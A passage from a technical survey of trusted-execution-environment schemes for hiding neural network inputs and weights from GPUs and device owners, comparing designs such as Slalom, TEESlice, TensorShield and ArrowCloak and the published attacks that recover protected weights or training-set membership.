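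*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach, using three servers, two of which have enclaves. Both enclaves hold the layer's input and weights. They split each into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and each enclave gives its GPU one part of the input and one part of the weights, along with blinded copies of both. The third server multiplies the random numbers used for blinding. Adding the three servers' results gives the layer's true output, but no single server has enough information to recover the input or the weights.

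The GPUs do all the multiplications, so the enclaves have nothing to prepare in advance. This lets Goten train networks as well as run them. Slalom's blinding doesn't work for training, because the weights change after every batch of data, which makes each stored u useless. Training a VGG-11 network, Goten processed 6.84 times as many images per hour as an enclave-only system. Ng and colleagues calculated this figure from timings on separate machines. Their cloud servers had GPUs but no working SGX, so they timed the GPUs and the network connection in the cloud and the enclave's work on a desktop computer.

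Goten assumes that the operators of its three servers never pool their data, and Ng and colleagues suggest using competing cloud companies as the operators. Goten can't protect a model on a customer's laptop, where one person controls all the hardware. The servers also need a connection of at least 100 megabits per second, below which Goten loses its advantage over the enclave-only system.

DarKnight removes the preparation by mixing inputs together. Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *DarKnight*, combine K inputs with one list of random numbers to form K + 1 mixtures, and send each to a different GPU. With two inputs, the mixtures are

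zᵢ = aᵢx₁ + bᵢx₂ + cᵢr, for i = 1, 2, 3

where the enclave draws new secret coefficients each time. The GPUs return f(z₁), f(z₂) and f(z₃). This gives the enclave three equations with three unknowns, f(x₁), f(x₂) and f(r). It solves them and discards f(r). The GPUs have to process K + 1 mixtures to get K answers, so with four inputs they do 25% more work.

Processing four inputs at a time, DarKnight ran VGG-16 about 15 times faster than the enclave alone and 30% faster than Slalom, mainly because its enclave does not have to load and decrypt a stored u for each layer. Larger groups were slower because they exceeded the enclave's memory.

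DarKnight assumes that the GPUs do not share what they receive, because combining two mixtures in the right way cancels the random numbers. To protect against M cooperating GPUs, the enclave needs M lists of random numbers and K + M GPUs, plus one more GPU to check the results. Hashemi and colleagues consider a cloud in which attackers have broken into some of the machines, and they offer no proof of privacy against an operator who controls every GPU. The weights are visible on all the GPUs, as in Slalom.

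Origami, built by Narra and colleagues, saves time by blinding only the early layers. The GPU then runs the remaining layers, including activations, on unblinded data. With Origami, VGG-16 ran 12.7 times faster than in the enclave alone, compared with 10 times for Slalom on the same machine. For VGG-19, the figures were 15.1 and 11.

Origami assumes that an attacker cannot reconstruct the input from the later layers' data. To choose where to stop blinding, Narra and colleagues trained a neural network to rebuild images from each layer's output. The network failed from the sixth layer of VGG-16 onwards, counting pooling layers. This failure is much weaker evidence than Slalom's proof. The same attack failed on the third layer's output but succeeded on the fourth's. Since the fourth layer computes its output from the third's, the third's must have contained at least as much information about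 the image, which the attack failed to extract. A better attack might also succeed on the later layers.

Even if the image is safe, the GPU computes the final answer where the operator can see it. For medical images, an example Narra and colleagues give, that answer would be the diagnosis. Slalom hides both the input and the answer.

### Why each r can be used only once

If the enclave blinds two inputs with the same r, the operator can subtract one message from the other:

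(x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂

For two photos, the difference can show the outlines of both. The operator could also pose as a customer and submit their own image as x₂. Knowing x₂, they could calculate r and recover x₁ exactly.

Mixing a few stored lists of random numbers in new proportions each time does not solve the problem. Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) that this shortcut breaks several schemes for running language models and other networks on users' devices. Unlike Slalom, some of these schemes try to hide the weights by transforming them before the GPU receives them, and use random noise to keep the transformation secret.

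The shortcut is tempting because language models are large. Saini and colleagues tested a protected version of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a server with SGX. The model took 187 seconds to produce the first word fragment of its answer to a short prompt when the enclave computed the effect of fresh noise for every operation, and 3.6 seconds when it used stored noise.

To use stored noise, the enclave prepares K noise vectors n₁, …, n_K and their effects n₁W, …, n_KW at startup. For each query it draws random coefficients and computes

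- noise: m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K
- effect: mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

With K = 10, this takes about 0.7 MB of enclave memory per layer instead of 224 MB. The coefficients are new each time, but every m is a linear combination of the same ten vectors. In the attacked layers of LLaMA-3 8B, m has 14,336 entries, so the noise is confined to a subspace of at most 10 of the 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than K samples can find this subspace and filter out the noise with standard linear algebra.

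Saini and colleagues used this against two kinds of protection:

- In a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a model's weights into a secret order, they recovered the order and with it the weights. This took about 6 minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B and about 101 minutes per layer for a model with 405 billion weights, using a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The recovered model scored the same 82.34% on a mathematics test as the original and ran at full speed without the enclave.
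- Soter and TSQP check the GPU by mixing test inputs with known answers into the real data. Both build their tests from a small stored set. Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from the real data, so a dishonest operator could answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

They ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, not on deployed products. For TransLinkGuard, they also assumed that a practical version would use stored noise, because fresh noise would be too slow. However, the result follows from the algebra, and the attacks succeeded every time given enough samples. Storing more noise vectors only lengthened the attacks proportionally, and using a random subset for each query only increased the number of samples needed.

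Slalom is not vulnerable to this attack as long as it uses a new r for every input. It does reuse the vector s in Freivalds' check, but s stays inside the enclave, whereas Soter and TSQP send their test inputs to the GPU.

Limiting queries or monitoring for unusual ones could slow an attacker down but would not remove the flaw. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could instead compute fresh noise and its effects and send them to the device in batches. The device would then need a network connection to keep running, which removes one of the main reasons for putting the model on it.

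## Splitting a privately trained network, and what the exposed layers reveal

Slalom leaves every weight visible, and eNNclave protects the private weights only if the provider keeps the early layers exactly as published. Many providers would rather fine-tune the whole network on their own data, which usually gives the best accuracy. From 2020 onwards, several groups proposed that the provider train every layer, then choose a small part of the network to run in the TEE and run the rest on the GPU. This is fast because the TEE does little of the computation, but the part exposed on the GPU contains weights trained on private data.

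### Which part to hide

The designs differ in which part they hide, and each relies on a different assumption about the rest. The survey in *TEESlice* describes four of them:

| Design | Part in the TEE | Assumption about the part outside | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (2020) | Last layers | Only the last layers reveal who was in the training data | Prevent membership inference |
| Serdab (2020) | First layers | After a few layers, the data no longer resembles the input | Hide the user's input from a cloud server |
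| Magnitude (2022) | Weights with the largest absolute values | A network works badly if a few important weights are wrong | Prevent model stealing |
| SOTER (2022) | Randomly chosen middle layers | Multiplying the other layers' weights by a secret number conceals them | Prevent model stealing and detect false results |

All four assumptions came from experiments or rules of thumb, and none came with a proof that the exposed weights are useless to an attacker. Serdab was never meant to hide weights, so it has not failed at its task if an attacker can steal a model split in its way. Such a theft would still show that hiding the first layers does not protect a model.

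### A benchmark with a better-equipped attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested these designs against an attacker who also uses public pre-trained models. They reviewed 15 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and set aside five that did not fit their purpose, including Slalom, which exposes the weights, and eNNclave, which they considered too inaccurate. They sorted the other ten into five categories and tested one design from each, with settings taken from the original papers:

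- Last layers: DarkneTZ, with only the final classification layer in the TEE.
- First layers: Serdab, with the first four layers in the TEE.
- Largest weights: Magnitude, with the largest 1% of weights in the TEE.
- Middle layers: SOTER, with a random 20% of layers in the TEE.
- Non-linear layers: ShadowNet, which keeps these in the TEE and disguises the weights of the linear layers outside.

The attack has four steps:

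1. The attacker works out the network's architecture from the exposed part and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. They copy the exposed private weights into the matching places in the public model. The places that correspond to hidden weights keep their public values.
3. They send images to the protected model, collect the predicted labels, and train the combined network on them. This produces the stolen copy.
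4. For membership inference, they look at how confident the copy is about a given record. A second, small classifier uses this confidence to predict whether the record was in the original training data.

The number of queries the attacker sends must be less than 1% of the number of training examples, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues took this limit from earlier work. On a user's own device, only a query counter in the enclave could enforce it.

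The main experiments used three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16), and an appendix covers two larger ones (ResNet-34 and VGG-19). Each network was trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photos in ten classes) and UTKFace (faces labelled by race). The table gives averages over the 12 main combinations of network and dataset, as multiples of the same attack's accuracy against a fully hidden network. It also shows one combination in detail.

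| Protection | Stealing, relative accuracy | Membership inference, relative accuracy | Accuracy of stolen copy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all weights exposed) | 4.28 | 1.39 | 81.6% |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 | 70.1% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 | 74.8% |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 1.16 | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 | 78.5% |
| Everything in the TEE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.4% |

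The paper's introduction gives somewhat different figures. Stealing scores 3.76 to 3.92, compared with 4.24 when all weights are exposed, and membership inference scores 1.16 to 1.28, compared with 1.36. The extended paper covers all 20 combinations and reports 3.85 to 4.56 for stealing, compared with 4.57, and 1.16 to 1.36 for membership inference, compared with 1.37. By any of these figures, stealing a partly hidden network was nearly as easy as stealing an exposed one.

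DarkneTZ shows why so few queries are enough. The exposed layers have already learned to turn an image into features suited to the private task. Only the last layer, which sorts those features into classes, is missing, so the attacker can train a replacement from a few hundred labelled examples.

### How to read the ratios

The two kinds of ratio have different scales. Guessing membership is right 50% of the time, so the membership ratio can't exceed 2. SOTER's 1.16 means the attack was right about 58% of the time, and the 1.39 for an exposed network means about 69%. Partial hiding therefore reduced membership inference, and SOTER, which put the most layers in the TEE, removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

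The stealing ratios depend on how well the attacker does against a fully hidden network, and in these tests the attacker did very badly. On CIFAR-10, copies of fully hidden networks scored between 11% and 24%, while guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. A better black-box attack or more queries would shrink the ratios, but the split designs would be no safer, because the copies in the last column would still come close to the original's accuracy.

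UTKFace also lowers the averages. Copies of fully hidden networks already scored 45% to 49% on it, and the originals scored about 90%, so no attack could raise accuracy to much more than double the baseline. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, exposing all the weights made copies five to seven times as accurate.

A few combinations were well protected. With ResNet-34, hiding the largest 1% of weights limited the stolen copy's accuracy to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% on UTKFace, about the same as hiding the whole network (12.1% and 46.2%). But the same setting on the smaller ResNet-18 let the attacker reach 89.9% on CIFAR-10, a difference that a provider could not have predicted from the design.

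### Why no single split point works

The obvious remedy is to hide more of the network. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest hidden part that would be enough. If C is a way of splitting the network, they wanted the C with the least computation in the TEE for which

| attack accuracy with C − attack accuracy with everything hidden | < Δ

where Δ is the extra risk that the provider will accept. They increased the hidden part in steps and repeated both attacks each time. The extended paper gives the results for all 20 combinations of network and task. The figures below are the average share of the network's computation that had to move into the TEE, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

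| Part hidden | To stop stealing | To stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 83% (37–100%) | 21% (3–55%) |
| First layers | 94% (39–100%) | 71% (38–98%) |
| Largest weights | 82% (5–100%) | 53% (27–77%) |
| Random middle layers | 97% (61–100%) | 46% (0.1–84%) |

When Zhang and colleagues hid layers starting from the last, they had to hide the entire network in 12 of the 20 combinations to prevent stealing, leaving nothing to run on the GPU. The amount they had to hide also varied by task. AlexNet needed all its computation in the TEE for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39% for STL-10 and UTKFace. Even the two VGG networks, which have similar designs, needed different amounts for the same task.

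A provider would therefore have to repeat the search for every new model and dataset, training many stolen copies each time. The result would hold only for the attacks used in the search. The share of computation also leaves out the time that an early enclave needs to load dense layers.

The last column partly supports DarkneTZ. Hiding the end of the network stopped membership inference with much less computation than hiding the beginning, so membership information does seem to be concentrated near the end. But hiding only one layer, as DarkneTZ recommends, was not enough, and DarkneTZ's assumption does not hold for model stealing.

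Zhang and colleagues trace all these failures to the order of the steps. When the provider trains the network before splitting it, the private data has already changed every weight. Moving the split point changes how much of this information is exposed, but some stays exposed unless the whole network is in the TEE. An attacker can then use the public original to help fill in what is missing. Zhang and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that the provider decides which weights will be exposed before any private training begins.

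### TEESlice: split first, then train

TEESlice starts from a frozen public backbone, as eNNclave does. The difference is where the private layers go. eNNclave adds them all after the backbone, so they can only work with the backbone's finished features. TEESlice attaches many small private layers, called slices, along the length of the backbone, where they can correct its features early on. The provider builds the model in four steps:

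1. Fix the backbone. The provider downloads a public network and freezes it. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout, even when the model to be protected was a VGG-16 or an AlexNet.

2. Add slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a layer shortly after it. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. The training program multiplies each slice's output by a number α, which it learns together with the slice's weights. A slice with a small α has little influence on the answer. The training also penalises complexity, which pushes unneeded slices towards small values of α.

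3. Prune. The program deletes every slice with α below 0.05, then continues in rounds. If the model's accuracy is above 99% of the original's, it deletes the slices with the smallest α and retrains the rest. If not, it only retrains. It keeps the last version that met the accuracy target.

4. Deploy. The slices go into the enclave, along with the backbone's non-linear layers. The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers.

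Every weight ever trained on private data is in the enclave, so no security setting needs tuning. Pruning affects only speed and accuracy. Building and pruning the slices took as long in total as training the original network.

The data that passes between the enclave and the GPU also needs protection. The user knows the input and has the whole backbone, so they can calculate the first layers' outputs, but once a slice has added its contribution, the data reveals something about that slice. An attacker who sees a hidden linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights, a danger that *TEESlice* describes and that also affects the MLCapsule prototype. An attacker might also alter the GPU's results slightly and watch how the enclave's next message changes.

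TEESlice addresses both problems with techniques from Slalom. The enclave blinds everything it sends to the GPU and uses Freivalds' check on the results. Slalom uses blinding to hide the user's input from the server's operator, while TEESlice uses it to hide the slices from the user. TEESlice also prevents an attack possible in eNNclave, where the attacker can send freely chosen features to the private layers. In TEESlice, the attacker has to start from an ordinary input, as long as the enclave checks the GPU's results often enough to catch tampering.

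### How secure and how accurate it is

Against the benchmark's attacks, TEESlice performed almost as well as hiding the whole network. Stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden network in the 12 main combinations, and 1.32 times as accurate in all 20. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the copy reached 10.9% accuracy, lower than the 15.4% for full hiding. TEESlice did less well on CIFAR-10, where copies of VGG-16 reached 30.9%, compared with 14.6% for full hiding.

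The exposed weights cannot explain this difference, because they contain no private information. The difference may come from the structure of the attacker's copy, which is built around ResNet-18 in an attack on TEESlice but starts from a public VGG-16 in an attack on a hidden VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker between 50 and 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full hiding (p = 0.81).

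Membership inference against TEESlice scored 50% in every combination, the same as guessing and the same as against a fully hidden network, so exposing the backbone did not help the attack. The training data may still be at risk, because the label-only attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues works even on fully hidden models, though it might need more queries than the benchmark allows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TEESlice causes no loss of accuracy, based on an average relative loss of 0.34%. The average conceals larger changes in both directions:

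| Original network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5 → 93.7 | 79.9 → 76.8 | 87.5 → 86.2 | 87.0 → 88.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 91.1 → 91.8 | 81.0 → 76.5 | 88.2 → 86.2 | 87.7 → 89.6 |
| VGG-16 | 91.6 → 93.1 | 73.0 → 73.1 | 89.7 → 89.4 | 89.2 → 89.5 |
| VGG-19 | 92.5 → 92.7 | 71.4 → 73.2 | 89.6 → 90.7 | 90.0 → 89.5 |

The second number in every pair is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with slices, so some of the gains for the VGG networks may reflect the change of network rather than the method. The top row is the fairest test because the original and the backbone have the same architecture. In that row, TEESlice lost 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points on three tasks and gained 1.3 on the fourth. On CIFAR-100, both ResNets lost more than the 1% that the pruning procedure is supposed to allow. These losses are modest but similar in size to the 1.5 to 2.8 points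 that Schlögl and Böhme measured for eNNclave, so TEESlice's accuracy advantage may be smaller than its designers' comparison with eNNclave suggests.

### How fast it is

Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700, which supports SGX, and a GeForce GTX 1080 GPU. The table gives images per second. TEESlice's speed varies by task because each task has different slices.

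| Original network | Entirely in the enclave | Unprotected, CPU | Unprotected, GPU | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 61 | 495 | 41–86 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7 | 80 | 289 | 47–65 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7 | 46 | 102 | 40–61 |
| VGG-16 | 1.6 | 11 | 103 | 42–73 |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 84 | 52–71 |

TEESlice's headline result is an average speed-up of 18 times over running the whole network in the enclave, across the three main networks. VGG-16 contributes most to this average, with speed-ups of 27 to 47 times. But TEESlice replaces VGG-16 with a smaller network, and running ResNet-18 in the enclave instead of VGG-16 would alone be five times faster. For ResNet-18, where the two architectures match, TEESlice is 6 to 8.5 times faster than the enclave, 4 to 6 times slower than the unprotected GPU, and 1.2 to 1.7 times slower than the unprotected CPU.

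The GPU contributes little to the gain. When the backbone ran on the CPU outside the enclave, the ResNet-18 version still processed 38 to 49 images a second. A breakdown of the running time explains why:

- Computing the slices in the enclave: 40%
- Moving data between the enclave and the GPU: 36%
- Computing non-linear layers in the enclave: 21%
- Running the backbone on the GPU: 3%

Transfers and non-linear layers take more than half of the time because the enclave is involved at every layer. A faster GPU could save at most 3%. The slices account for 3.4% of the network's computation on average, and TEESlice used 32 to 64 MB of enclave memory, so it avoids paging even on early SGX chips.

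These times exclude the preparation for blinding, which every input needs, as in Slalom. Either the enclave does this work in advance, or the provider does it and sends the results to the device. The paper's reviewers asked what happens when a heavily used device runs out of prepared numbers. Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could request a new batch once less than 5% remained. That works, but the device then needs an occasional connection, and the more it is used, the more data it must download.

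TEESlice specifies that the enclave never reuses its random numbers, which rules out Saini and colleagues' attack on stored noise. A developer who mixed noise from a small stored set to reduce downloads would expose the data around each slice.

### Extending TEESlice to transformers

Language models suit this approach because providers often fine-tune them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional layers beside them. These LoRA layers can serve as slices. To prune them, *TEESlice* ranks the layers by the sum of the absolute values of their weights instead of training α, which is hard to do in such large networks.

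Blinding is harder in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their attention step multiplies two intermediate results, q and k, that both depend on the input. If the enclave blinds them with random numbers r and s, the GPU returns

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The enclave needs qk. It can compute rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the input, and computing them takes as much work as computing qk directly. The proposed solution is to replace some attention steps with simpler ones that only multiply data by fixed weights. The simpler steps are less accurate, so a trainable number in each layer determines which steps to replace.

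The main test used vision transformers, which process images, although the paper describes them as large language models. On three image tasks, the versions with pruned LoRA layers were within 0.8 percentage points of the originals, and the slices needed about 0.09% of the computation. The paper gives no running times for them. In a separate test with BART, a language model from 2019, stolen copies averaged 55.5% on three text tasks, compared with 56.1% when the whole model was hidden and 81.5% when it was fully exposed. BART is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how fast the method would be on a model with billions of weights, where attention and data transfers take far longer.

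### TensorShield: choosing the hidden part by measurement

Not everyone accepted that training first is a mistake. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, train the whole network on private data and then try to find the weights that matter most to a thief. They work with individual tensors, the blocks of weights inside a layer, and give each tensor k a score:

score = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ × (1 − cos(A, B))

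The first factor measures how much the tensor's weights contributed to learning the private task. It multiplies each weight's latest change, Δwᵢ, by that weight's effect on the training error L, then averages over all n weights so that large tensors don't score highly just for being large.

The second factor compares the private network with the public one it started from. A and B are heat maps showing which parts of an image influence each network's decision. If the maps are alike, their cosine similarity is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. Such a tensor may be important, but the attacker can get something equivalent from the public model, so there is little point in hiding it.

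Sun and colleagues then hide the highest-scoring tensors, adding more until a simulated thief does no better than against a fully hidden network. Fully training the thief's copy for every candidate set of tensors would take too long, but they found that the first 20 or so rounds are enough, because a copy that will end up accurate starts with a lower error and improves at a different rate. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, hiding the nine highest-ranked layers was enough.

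To save more time, the system masks data passing between the TEE and the rest of the device only where that data differs clearly between training records and other records. It also measures the performance of the device's processors to decide whether to run each hidden tensor inside the TEE or outside it with disguised weights. On a phone-class chip, the CPU is sometimes faster than the GPU for small operations.

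Sun and colleagues tested TensorShield on a HiKey 960 development board and a Raspberry Pi, using four networks and four image datasets. Stolen copies were 1.03 times as accurate as copies of fully hidden networks, and membership inference was no more accurate than against those networks. TensorShield ran 4.3 times faster on average than Occlumency, which keeps the whole computation in the TEE, and 5.9 times faster than GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers. The researchers also retested DarkneTZ and Serdab and confirmed that both leak. Compared with these designs, TensorShield cut the accuracy of stealing by 29% on average and of membership inference by 23%. The researchers add that for simple networks, hiding only the last layer is often enough to stop membership inference.

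If these results hold up, a provider could fine-tune every layer and still expose most of the network. There are several reasons for caution:

- The procedure stops adding tensors when its simulated attack fails, and the evaluation then uses the same kind of attack, with the same limit of 1% of the training data. A score close to 1 is what the procedure was built to produce. A different attack, or one with more queries, might get more out of the exposed weights.
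- The original networks were less accurate than in the earlier benchmark. ResNet-18 reached 60.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% for Zhang and colleagues, so there was less to steal.
- TensorShield chooses which data to mask by how much it reveals about membership. Unmasked data on both sides of a hidden linear layer would give the user the input and output pairs needed to solve for its weights. The simulated thief uses only labels, so it would not detect this.

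The comparison did not include TEESlice, so the experiments do not show whether TEESlice or TensorShield is faster or more accurate on the same device. TEESlice's guarantee relies on the exposed weights already being public, while TensorShield's relies on the failure of particular attacks. The guarantees of DarkneTZ and Magnitude also relied on the failure of particular attacks before the 2023 benchmark.

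Most of the evidence for both systems comes from their own designers. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the proposed defences address model theft, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers. Huang and colleagues list partitioned execution as one of the places where an attacker on a phone can recover protected models or private data, and describe existing defences as partial and resource-intensive.

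## Disguising weights before they leave the enclave

TEESlice keeps every privately trained weight off the GPU. Other designs disguise private weights by transforming them before sending them to the GPU. The provider can then train every layer, an ordinary GPU still does the large multiplications, and whoever controls the machine sees only transformed numbers. The TEE uses the transformation to correct each result.

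In the general form, the TEE or the provider chooses two secret matrices A and B that are easy to invert, and gives the GPU

W′ = AWB

For an input x, written as a row of numbers, the TEE sends the GPU xA⁻¹. The GPU returns (xA⁻¹)(AWB) = xWB, and the TEE multiplies this by B⁻¹ to get xW. A design can also add a mask R to the weights, giving W′ = W + R. The TEE then subtracts xR from the GPU's result.

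If the weights were disguised with fully random matrices, the TEE would do as much work undoing the disguise as computing the layer. Slalom cannot blind its weights for the same reason. Designers have therefore mostly used special matrices that are quick to undo, and the attacks exploit the properties of the weights that those matrices leave unchanged.

The TEE must also hide the data passing through each layer. ArrowCloak, like TEESlice, uses Slalom's blinding for this and needs the same preparation for every input.

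### Seven disguises and what they cost the TEE

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the published schemes to formulas. The table gives seven of these formulas for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the size used in BERT-Base, a small language model. Computing such a layer directly takes 589,824 multiplications per token (a word or word fragment). W is the layer's weight matrix, and each of its columns holds the weights for one output.

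| Design | What the GPU receives | What the TEE stores | Correction per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | All weights times one number μ | μ, changed periodically | 768 divisions |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffled columns | The order | Reordering only |
| ShadowNet | Scaled and shuffled columns, plus a mask | Scales, order and mask | Subtraction of the mask's effect, 768 divisions, reordering |
| TSQP | Quantised weights without their scale s | s | 768 multiplications |
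| GroupCover | Columns mixed within k groups, then shuffled | One mixing matrix per group, the order | 589,824 ÷ k multiplications, reordering |
| LoRO | W + UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each | U and V | 1,536 × r multiplications |
| ArrowCloak | Scaled columns plus multiples of one vector v, shuffled | v, two numbers per column, the order | About 2,300 multiplications, reordering |

ShadowNet's mask changes every weight, so working out its effect requires too much computation to run in the TEE. The GPU does it instead, which exposes information about the mask. Zhang and colleagues had already found in their 2023 benchmark that ShadowNet did almost nothing to stop model stealing.

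TSQP is for quantised networks, which store each weight as a small whole number and multiply it by a shared scale s to recover the weight's real size. TSQP keeps s inside the TEE. The provider also retrains the network so that its weights look less like those of the public model it came from.

GroupCover replaces each column with a combination of several columns from its group. This hides more than shuffling does, but the number of groups k is small, so the TEE still does a sizeable fraction of the layer's work.

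LoRO's mask also changes every weight, but it is built from far fewer numbers. The mask is the product UVᵀ, so the TEE computes its effect on an input x by first computing xU, which has only r entries, and then multiplying by Vᵀ. Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed this in *LoRO* (2025) to fix a statistical weakness they found in earlier schemes. They report that inference took 1.49 times as long with LoRO and 112 times as long inside the TEE, presumably compared with an unprotected model.

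These corrections require relatively few multiplications, but in measurements each took longer than the layer's own multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, timed a layer of this size on 768 tokens. The GPU needed 0.23 milliseconds for the multiplication. In the TEE, undoing the scaling took 0.87 milliseconds, removing the simplest low-rank mask (r = 1) took 3.05, and reordering the columns, which involves no arithmetic, took 4.12.

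A full block of BERT-Base protected with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds in total. The GPU took about 6 milliseconds, corrections in the TEE took 461, and data transfers took 390. Preparing the disguise took the rest. The prototype ran Python code inside the enclave, so better code would reduce the total, but a faster GPU would make almost no difference.

### Why shuffling and scaling hide so little

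Suppose a public model has a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a provider fine-tunes it slightly:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Private weights | (3.1, 0.9) | (−0.9, 2.1) |

The TEE multiplies column 1 by 2 and column 2 by 0.5, then swaps them. The GPU receives (−0.45, 1.05) and (6.2, 1.8).

For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 0.15 and 14.2. The TEE swaps these back and undoes the scaling to recover the private layer's outputs, 14.2 ÷ 2 = 7.1 and 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3.

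Now consider an attacker who has downloaded the public model. A column can be drawn as an arrow, and multiplying it by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction. The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| Exposed column | Similarity to public column 1 | Similarity to public column 2 |
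|---|---|---|
| (−0.45, 1.05) | −0.083 | 0.998 |
| (6.2, 1.8) | 0.999 | −0.180 |

The matches are obvious, so the attacker knows the order of the columns. To estimate the scaling, they stretch or shrink each exposed column to the length of its public counterpart. This gives (3.04, 0.88) and (−0.88, 2.06), which are both about 2% shorter than the private columns but point in exactly the same directions. The attacker has now recovered the changes in direction from the private training.

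Real layers are easier to match than this one because two unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Across three models and four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006 on average, or an angle of about 2 degrees. The distance to the next most similar public column was 0.80, or about 78 degrees. Fine-tuning changes directions so little because the private model relies on what the public one has already learned.

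### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch. It matches each exposed column to the public column with the closest direction, rescales it, and then briefly trains the resulting model on a small labelled dataset to correct the remaining errors in length. The attacker collects the labels through queries, within the 1% limit used in the 2023 benchmark.

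Wang and colleagues tested the attack against SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and a similar scheme called Tempo. The targets were BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 and ViT-Base (an image model), using seven datasets in total. The matching and the length adjustment were both over 98% accurate. Stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model, compared with 1.70 times when nothing was hidden. TSQP's retraining did not stop the attack, because the provider can move the weights only so far from the public ones before the model loses too much accuracy. Wang and colleagues left out GroupCover because of its high overhead, so they did not test whether it resists the attack.

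Earlier designers missed the problem partly because they tested their schemes with a weaker attack, which loads the disguised weights into a model unchanged and tries to repair them by training. When Zhou and colleagues repeated this test on several schemes, the copies averaged only about 40% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights and started from the public model. A scheme can therefore pass this test easily and still be vulnerable to an attacker who compares columns.

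### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to hide directions as well. The TEE forms a secret combination of all the private columns,

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

and replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret and differ between columns. It then shuffles the result. Adding v turns every arrow away from its original direction. The correction remains cheap because the TEE computes the single number x·v once per token, then subtracts qᵢ(x·v) from each output and divides by pᵢ.

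The ArrowMatch attack did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than an attack did against a fully hidden model. On a machine with SGX, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave.

Wang and colleagues also argued that removing the disguise is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. In LWE, an attacker has to find secret numbers from many linear equations modulo a fixed number, each with a small random error. In ArrowCloak's version, the changes made by fine-tuning serve as the errors.

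Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found three flaws in this argument:

- A proof of hardness has to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues only showed that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE.
- The conversion to whole numbers multiplies every matrix by the same large factor. A product of two matrices then contains the factor twice, while the other terms contain it once, so the equation no longer holds.
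- LWE requires a uniformly random public matrix and independent errors. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights.

A bad proof does not make a scheme breakable, but Liu and colleagues broke it too. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, uses the fact that all the masks in a layer are multiples of the same v:

1. Find v's direction. The exposed columns differ from one another mostly along v, and a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) finds the direction of greatest variation.
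2. Remove it. The attacker deletes the part of every exposed and public column that lies along this direction. In BERT-Base, this leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions free of the mask.
3. Match the columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch, but require each public column to have exactly one partner.
4. Estimate each column's scaling and its share of the mask by least squares, and undo both.

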